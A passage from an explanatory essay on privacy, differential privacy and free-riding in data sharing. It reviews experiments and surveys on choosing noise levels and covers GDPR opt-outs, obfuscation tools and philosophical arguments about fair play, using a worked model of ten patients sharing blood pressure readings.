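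People also respond unevenly to the size of the return. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, which studied games where players decide only once, doubling the return on each token from 0.4 to 0.8 changed average contributions by less than one percentage point in one version and by about five in another. Neither change was statistically significant. But Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, combined 27 studies covering 711 groups and found that higher returns raise contributions, as do letting players communicate and keeping the same people together. Experienced players contributed less.

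### Adding noise to what people gave

Dekel, Cummings and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior*, added differential privacy to the public-goods game. They recruited 328 people at Cornell University and put them in groups of eight. In each of seven rounds, each player divided $10 between herself and a group account. Each dollar in the account earned her 30 cents and earned each of the other seven players 30 or 50 cents, depending on the session.

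At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random, paid everyone according to it and announced what each player had given while she stood facing the others. In a round with a 50 per cent chance of noise, the announcement was equally likely to be the true amount or a random whole number from 0 to 10. Any given announcement was then twelve times as likely if the player had given that amount as if she had given a different one, so ε was the natural logarithm of 12, or about 2.5.

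| Chance that the announced amount is random | ε | Average share of the $10 given |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0 | 30.9% |
| **95%** | 0.5 | 32.1% |
| **75%** | 1.5 | 37.0% |
| **50%** | 2.5 | 36.8% |
| **25%** | 3.5 | 41.3% |
| **5%** | 5.3 | 44.5% |
| **0%** | No limit | 46.9% |

Players gave more when others were more likely to learn the truth. Each increase of 1 in ε raised gifts by about 7 per cent, up to an ε of 5.3. The estimate from the first round, before players knew that the level of privacy would change, was similar at 6 per cent, though less precise. Players seem to have understood the rules fairly well, since they answered 85 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly at the first attempt.

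This experiment measures how privacy affects giving. The experimenters set the noise, and the players chose only how much to give. The noise did not directly harm the group, because the payments depended on the true gifts. Players therefore never had to weigh their own privacy against an accurate result, which is the choice each of the ten patients faces.

Privacy makes free-riding more comfortable for a player who may want to hide that she gave little, but it makes a patient who wants to hide her blood pressure more willing to contribute. The 7 per cent figure therefore can't be used to estimate the privacy cost in the noise models.

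The experiment suggests that a hospital could try publishing how much noise each patient added, while keeping the readings themselves secret, so that other patients would notice free-riding. Nobody knows whether patients would respond as the Cornell players did. The amount of noise could also reveal something about a patient's readings, if patients with worrying readings tend to add more.

### Can people choose an epsilon?

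*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) reports a study in which 100 people read a short tutorial explaining that a larger ε means less noise, and only 56 then passed a quiz on the basics. The participants were going to act as data controllers choosing ε for a whole dataset, not for their own records, but patients setting their own noise would need the same basic knowledge.

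Better explanations help somewhat. *Models Matter* (2024) tests several descriptions of local and central noise, using true-or-false questions about what could still leak. Privacy labels, modelled on food nutrition labels, worked best. *We Need a Standard* (2025) cites earlier research that found written descriptions ineffective, and other research that found figures for the risk improved understanding, though people with weak number skills still struggled. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024), a review, adds that people also need to know what good their data would do. In the hospital's case, that means knowing how much one record improves the average, which is half of the calculation in the models.

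Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023), in *To Share or Not to Share*, avoided the problem by translating ε into a risk. They asked 311 people, mostly in the UK, to imagine sharing either their medical records for research or a month of chat messages for a language-learning app. Each person chose 225 times whether to share, and each time the screen showed a risk in the form "In 1 out of ω cases data misuse can occur", with a number in place of ω. The table shows the ε at which half of the answers were refusals. A zero means that most people refused even with very strong protection.

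| People in the dataset | Chat messages | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 0 | 0.08 |
| **10,000** | 0 | 0.80 |
| **100,000** | 0.38 | 2.18 |
| **1 million** | 1.58 | 4.02 |
| **10 million** | 3.01 | 5.93 |

People were much more protective of their chats than of their medical records, and they accepted a higher ε in larger datasets. The second result is partly due to the study's design. Weiss and colleagues calculated the risk with a formula that gives a lower figure for a larger dataset at the same ε. Participants saw only that figure, not ε, and nobody told them that differential privacy was involved.

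The thresholds resemble the limits in Ghosh and Ligett's model, where each person joins if ε is low enough. They are probably rough, because the choices were hypothetical and the median participant spent less than ten minutes on the entire study, or under three seconds per choice. Scores on a standard questionnaire about privacy concerns also correlated only weakly with people's thresholds (−0.16). A hospital that estimated its patients' c from a survey might learn little about what they would do.

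It is unclear whether ε measures what people worry about. *Privacy Elasticity* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) discusses an objection from Hotz and colleagues that ε limits the proportional increase in a risk, while people may care about the absolute increase. An ε of 0.7 allows a risk to double, which could mean going from one in a million to two in a million, or from one in ten to one in five.

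### Companies set the noise

In the large systems that use local noise, the company chooses ε. Dekel and colleagues' 2022 paper describes how Apple estimates what types of health data people keep on their iPhones. Each phone sends one answer a day, after adding noise with an ε of 2. The user can only decide whether to take part. Google has used local noise to collect data on web browsing, and Microsoft has used it to collect data on app use in Windows 10.

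Values of ε vary widely. Researchers found that another Apple system used an ε of 16 per day, which allows a result to be nearly nine million times as likely under one record as under another. Even at an ε of 2 per day, a month of daily reports has a total ε of 60, which is a much weaker guarantee. Dekel and colleagues think that most users don't know how much protection they get.

The closest model for these systems is therefore one in which the collector announces the protection and people decide whether to join, not the noise-choosing game. Users who distrust the company can still add their own noise with tools such as TrackMeNot, but they do so outside the company's system.

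Dekel and colleagues work out what ε a company would choose if it cared only about accuracy. A phone maker wants to know what share of its phones have a defect, and asks owners to run a test that sends back a randomised yes or no. More noise makes each answer less useful but persuades more owners to take part. Let η be the proportional change in the number of participants for each unit increase in ε. It is negative, because people leave as protection weakens. The best choice satisfies

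e^ε = (η − 1)/(η + 1)

if η is below −1. Otherwise the company does best with no noise at all. For it to choose the same ε as the two coins, about 1.1, η would have to be −2, so that raising ε by 0.1 would drive away almost a fifth of the participants. Users who don't know what ε is won't react that strongly. A company might still add noise to satisfy the law or protect its reputation.

### Opting out

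Refusing to share data is the extreme case of adding noise to it. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation made it easier to refuse online tracking when it took effect in 2018. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) used data from a company that tracks visitors to many travel websites to compare visitors covered by the law with those elsewhere. They found that the number of consumers the company could observe fell by 12.5 per cent.

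The data on the remaining consumers became more useful. The company could follow them for longer, and advertisers valued them more highly on average, which made up for some of the loss. Aridor, Che and Salz suggest that many of those who opted out had previously protected themselves by deleting their cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. Someone who deletes her cookies every week looks like a new person each time, so the company's records fill up with short, misleading histories. Deleting cookies works like adding local noise to the data, and opting out removes that noise.

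A noisy record can do more harm than a missing one if the collector can't tell which records are noisy. The tracking company couldn't give the misleading histories less weight, because it didn't know which ones came from deleted cookies.

The fall of 12.5 per cent is not evidence of free-riding. A traveller who refuses tracking may dislike being watched or distrust the company, and she may have no use for what it learns from the data. To free-ride, she would have to benefit from what the company learns from everyone else. Someone who stops an AI company from training on her conversations but keeps using its chatbot is closer to free-riding, since other people's conversations may improve the model she uses. But she might refuse for the same reasons as the traveller, and a count of opt-outs can't distinguish those reasons from free-riding.

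### What a direct test would look like

The experiment closest to a direct test is in *Collective Privacy Recovery* (Pournaras, Ballandies and colleagues, 2023). A smartphone app recorded more than 27,000 real decisions about sharing data from sensors such as the phone's location tracker. For each of 64 combinations of sensor, recipient and purpose, people chose to share all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of the readings. Choosing how many readings to share is fairly close to choosing a precision, since an average of a quarter as many independent readings has a quarter of the precision.

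People decided how much to share, first in an unpaid round and then in two paid rounds. Compared with the unpaid round, their privacy, measured by how much they held back, fell by 44 per cent in the first paid round and 46 per cent in the second. Payment can therefore change how much people share, as the models predict, although the unpaid round always came first, so the order may have had some effect.

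Pournaras and colleagues then had software assistants choose among the decisions each person had already made, so that the total matched what a service needed. On average, this recovered 77 per cent of the privacy lost when people were paid to share. But the result was calculated afterwards, so it doesn't show that people would keep to such a plan when they could do better by abandoning it. The payments also depended on how much each person shared, not on the accuracy of any result, so nobody had a reason to rely on other people's data.

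In a direct test of the models, participants would supply a real and somewhat sensitive figure, such as their weight or income, and choose how much noise to add to it. Everyone would then receive a payment that rose with the accuracy of the group's average. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Such a test would have to separate free-riding from concern for privacy, because both lead people to add noise. Experimenters could have each group vote on one amount of noise for everyone, then compare that with the amounts people choose for themselves. Voters would consider the accuracy gained from everyone's data, so similar people would vote for the social optimum but add more noise when choosing individually. If people chose the same amount both times, they would not be free-riding, even if they added a lot of noise.

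The experimenters could also vary the size of the group. If p is 2, people in a group of a hundred should send records less than a quarter as precise as those sent in a group of ten. If p is 3, the records should be a little under a third as precise. The models' predictions for large groups depend heavily on p, so even a rough estimate of p from real choices would be useful.

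## Is it unfair to add noise while others share accurate data?

Economists call the ten patients free-riders because each adds more noise than would be best for the group. In everyday speech the word is an accusation, but the economics alone doesn't justify one. When all ten choose a precision of 0.171, the result is wasteful, but nobody exploits anybody, because everyone's record is equally precise. A patient who cuts her precision to 0.044 after all ten have promised 0.368 looks much worse, because she gains at the expense of the nine who kept the promise.

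### The charges against hiding

In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that an ordinary city dweller can't avoid surveillance, because cameras record her from the moment she leaves her apartment. They recommend obfuscation, which means producing noise that resembles real data to make the real data harder to use. Nissenbaum helped develop TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides real searches among decoys. After a lecture on it, a woman in the audience said the false searches troubled her because they were dishonest.

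Critics also call obfuscators free-riders. If a company tracks whoever is easiest to track, people who hide shift its attention to those who don't. And someone who sends false searches to a free search engine uses a service funded by other people's data. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that they see nothing wrong with obfuscation if the tool is freely available to everyone and people who don't use it are no worse off. If either condition fails, the obfuscator has more to justify, and a secret tool that harms those without it is the hardest to defend. Even then, they say, much of the blame may belong to the company, as a predator is to blame for eating the slowest animal in the herd.

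Anyone can add noise to a blood pressure reading, but doing so leaves the other patients with a less accurate average. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a 2018 review of the two authors' book in Issues in Science and Technology, Neil Chilson objects that they ask the wrong question. He thinks the key issue is whether everyone would be worse off if everyone did the same. In his view, the fact that anyone can add noise doesn't justify doing it, because that is what allows the harm to spread.

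For the ten patients, the answer to Chilson's question depends on c, which measures how much they care about privacy. If c is between 0.005 and about 0.32, they would do better if nobody added noise, but above that they do better if everyone adds it.

Another objection is that obfuscators pollute a common resource. Pawlick and Zhu suggest studying this as a public-goods game, since each user who adds noise degrades data that they all share. Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that the pollution is wrong only if the data deserve protection more than whatever the obfuscator is protecting does. A company's marketing records may not meet that test, but Brunton and Nissenbaum concede that a public health database might, and that a person who pollutes one has to justify doing so. But they would also ask whether the sacrifice expected of her is fair, and whether she has reliable assurances about who will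 see her data and for what purpose.

### Fair play

Philosophers have a principle for deciding when it is wrong to benefit from other people's efforts without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) traces its classic form to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom for a joint enterprise, they have a right to expect the same from those who benefited. John Rawls restated the principle in 1964, requiring that the scheme be just and benefit everyone in it, and limiting the duty to people who have accepted its benefits.

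Rawls also assumed that the benefits depend on nearly everyone cooperating. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, rejects this condition. He imagines a town that forbids watering lawns in the evening to maintain water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents ignored the rule. Someone who waters her lawn in the evening harms nobody, but he thinks she still takes unfair advantage of neighbours who follow the rule.

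The same argument applies to large studies. If a thousand patients have agreed to send true readings and one of them adds noise with a standard deviation of 30 points, the variance of the plain average rises only from 0.225 to 0.2259. She can truthfully say that no doctor will notice, but if Simmons is right, that doesn't excuse her.

Robert Nozick thought the principle would let people impose debts on one another. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and assign each adult one day a year to run it, playing records and telling stories. Even if you had sometimes opened your window to listen, he thought you would "surely not" have to give up a day when your turn came, since you might prefer to have no broadcasts and keep your day.

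Simmons replies that the listener is an innocent bystander, who received the benefits without accepting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* contrasts this with a case in which neighbours dig a well because the tap water is polluted. One resident refuses to help, then draws water from the well anyway. He has gone out of his way to take the benefit, so he owes a share of the cost.

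### A study whose findings reach everyone

A published average is more like the broadcasts than the well, because a patient benefits when her doctor reads the journal, whether or not she wanted the study to happen. If the duty comes from accepting a benefit, someone who never joined owes the hospital nothing. A patient who signed up and agreed to provide data of a certain precision is in a different position, because she chose to take part and others relied on her.

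According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Klosko, the principle's leading defender, thinks people must contribute their share even for benefits they can't refuse, if the benefits are worth the effort, everyone can be presumed to want them, and the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly. His main examples are basic needs such as physical security. Knowing how to treat a kidney disease might count for people who have it, though a slightly more accurate average might not. Simmons objects that such cases rest on a general duty to help supply essential goods, not on fairness.

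A patient who owes a fair share doesn't necessarily owe her true reading. When c is 1, each patient would have a cost of 1 if she relied only on her own reading, but 1.1 if all ten sent true readings. A scheme that required true readings would leave its members worse off than no scheme, so it would fail Klosko's first condition. The social optimum includes noise in every record, so a patient who adds that much is doing her part, and only noise beyond that amount is open to criticism.

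The social optimum may not be fair either when patients differ in how much they worry about privacy. Simmons argues that people owe a share of the burden in proportion to their share of the benefit. In the earlier group of five relaxed patients (c of 0.5) and five worried ones (c of 2), everyone gets the same average, so by his standard everyone should lose the same amount of privacy. But at the social optimum, the relaxed patients lose four times as much as the worried ones.

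| | Cost of each relaxed patient | Cost of each worried patient | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each chooses her own noise** | 0.586 | 0.554 | 5.70 |
| **Social optimum** | 0.454 | 0.302 | 3.78 |
| **Best arrangement with equal privacy losses** | 0.392 | 0.392 | 3.92 |

If losses were divided equally, the relaxed patients would send records twice as precise as those of the worried patients, instead of four times. This fair division would raise the total loss by less than 4 per cent. Even with equal losses, then, a worried patient can add more noise than a relaxed one without shirking, provided that her worry is genuine.

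### Is there a duty to share health data?

Some ethicists think patients have a duty to contribute even if they never joined a cooperative scheme. The philosopher John Harris argued that people have a moral duty to volunteer as research subjects, both because they have a duty to prevent serious harm to others and because it is unfair to free-ride on past volunteers. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, a reply to Harris, accepts that medical research is an important social good but concludes that he has shown only an imperfect duty, which leaves people free to decide when and how to fulfil it. A patient could meet it by joining a different study, so the hospital couldn't insist that she share her blood pressure.

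Ballantyne and Schaefer, in *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, use the duty to participate to justify more research on existing health data without individual consent, even where researchers could feasibly ask for it. Supporters make the same case for medical AI. They believe that consent rules delay or prevent its development, as Müller explains in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* (2022).

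How strong the duty is depends largely on how much sharing burdens the patient. *Revisiting consent for health information databanks* describes large health datasets as public goods and argues that people should contribute because doing so is cost-free. If that were true, c would be zero and nobody would want to add noise. Patients who add noise evidently think sharing carries some risk, though they may be overestimating it.

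Noise can strengthen the argument that patients must share their data when the privacy cost to them is small. In the example, an exact reading has a privacy cost of 1, while a noisy record at the optimal precision has a cost of 0.136. There is therefore a stronger case for demanding the noisy record than the exact one.

However, the case for accuracy is stronger when future patients are included. The optimum of 0.368 is calculated for only the ten contributors. If 90 other people rely on the average as much as the contributors do, the precision that minimises everyone's total cost is 0.794. With 190 others it is 1, which means no noise, so contributors can no longer defend adding noise by saying that the optimum contains some.

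But that best outcome leaves each of the ten with a cost of 1.1, compared with 0.614 if they choose their own noise, while the 190 others get a more accurate average for nothing. Brunton and Nissenbaum raise this problem by asking whether people with a rare disease owe it to others to take part in studies. They don't reject the idea, but they ask who bears the risk and who benefits, and they note that ethics doesn't generally require people to go beyond their duty. If society wants the ten to give up that much privacy, it has good reason to compensate them.

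### A company that profits from the data

People who use a search engine clearly accept its benefits. They choose to type each search, much as someone chooses to draw water from the well, whereas Nozick's neighbours forced their broadcasts on him. It is less clear that users belong to a cooperative scheme. Simmons doubts that citizens are bound to one another by fair play, because they usually think of public services as something they buy from the government with their taxes. Users of a free service are even more likely to see themselves as customers, who give the company data in exchange for using it. If so, any obligation they have is to the company, under its terms of service.

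Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that those terms deserve little respect when the company alone sets them, collects more than it needs and doesn't say what it will do with the data. They borrow another principle from Rawls, that a just society prefers the policy under which its worst-off members do best. They consider people who don't know what companies know about them to be among the worst off, and conclude that such people should be free to obfuscate as long as they don't violate anyone's basic rights.

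Chilson also objected to this in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that the obfuscator still benefits from the service, that an owner normally decides what counts as wasting its servers, and that sharing data brings consumers enormous benefits. He finds obfuscation easiest to justify against governments, since "targeted advertising is not targeted killing". He also does not accept that it mainly helps the weak. The book's own examples include car-sharing companies that placed fake orders with their rivals.

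Rawls requires that the scheme be just, which would release many users from any duty to a company that exploits them. Simmons rejects that condition too, and thinks people who accept benefits from an unjust scheme can still owe something in return. But they owe it in proportion to what they get, so users who receive little of the value of their data would owe little, and the injustice could outweigh even that.

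Whether adding noise is unfair also depends on how the company uses the data. Suppose a map app estimates traffic from its users' phones. A driver who sends false locations makes the estimates worse for other drivers, much as a patient's noise makes the average worse for other patients. But if the company also uses the locations to work out where similar people shop and what they will pay, the driver's noise protects them, as Ana protects Tom by keeping her data private. The same false location can therefore be unfair to other users and still benefit them.

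### Disclosed and hidden noise

Noise can make an average less accurate or merely fail to improve it, depending on how the hospital combines the records and what patients tell it. Suppose nine patients send data with the promised precision of 0.368. The table shows the variance of the average for different choices by the tenth patient.

| What the tenth patient does | Precision-weighted average | Plain average |
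|---|---|---|
| **Sends the promised 0.368** | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| **Sends nothing** | 0.302 | 0.302 |
| **Sends 0.044 and says so** | 0.298 | 0.470 |
| **Sends 0.044 and claims 0.368** | 0.470 | 0.470 |

If the average is weighted by precision and she declares her noise, her record improves it slightly. The others can complain that she helped less than she promised, but not that she made their average worse. With a plain average, the same record raises the variance by more than half, and everyone would be better off if she had stayed out. In general, adding a record to a plain average makes it less accurate if the record's variance is more than about twice that of each other record.

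If she declares her noise and the hospital still counts her record in full, the hospital shares responsibility for the damage, because it could have left the record out. If she hides the noise, she takes that choice away, and the hospital weights her record as if it were accurate. A precision-weighted average then does no better than a plain one.

A patient who needs the average has some reason to limit the noise she adds. If she plans to hide that noise, her best choice is a precision of 0.171, which gives a variance of 0.303, almost exactly the same as if she had sent nothing. Someone with no use for the average has no such reason, so the most harmful noise is likely to come from people who aren't free-riding.

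Hidden noise is also dishonest. Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that obfuscation misleads people, and defend it as most people would defend a lie told to prevent serious harm. They think a good purpose is necessary but not sufficient to justify it, and that an obfuscator should check whether she could protect herself in a less morally objectionable way.

A patient can usually protect her privacy without deceiving anyone, because she can add noise and say how much she added. The scale of Laplace noise, like the odds on Warner's spinner, can be public without weakening the protection. Hiding the amount gains her little privacy unless the amount itself would reveal something, as when only patients with alarming readings add a lot. If she hides it because the hospital would otherwise reject her record, she is deceiving the hospital to get around its rule.

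TrackMeNot's users don't have that alternative. The extension works only if the search engine can't tell the decoys from the real searches, because the company could delete any decoys it recognised. Users have to choose between deceiving the company, giving it their real searches and doing without its service.
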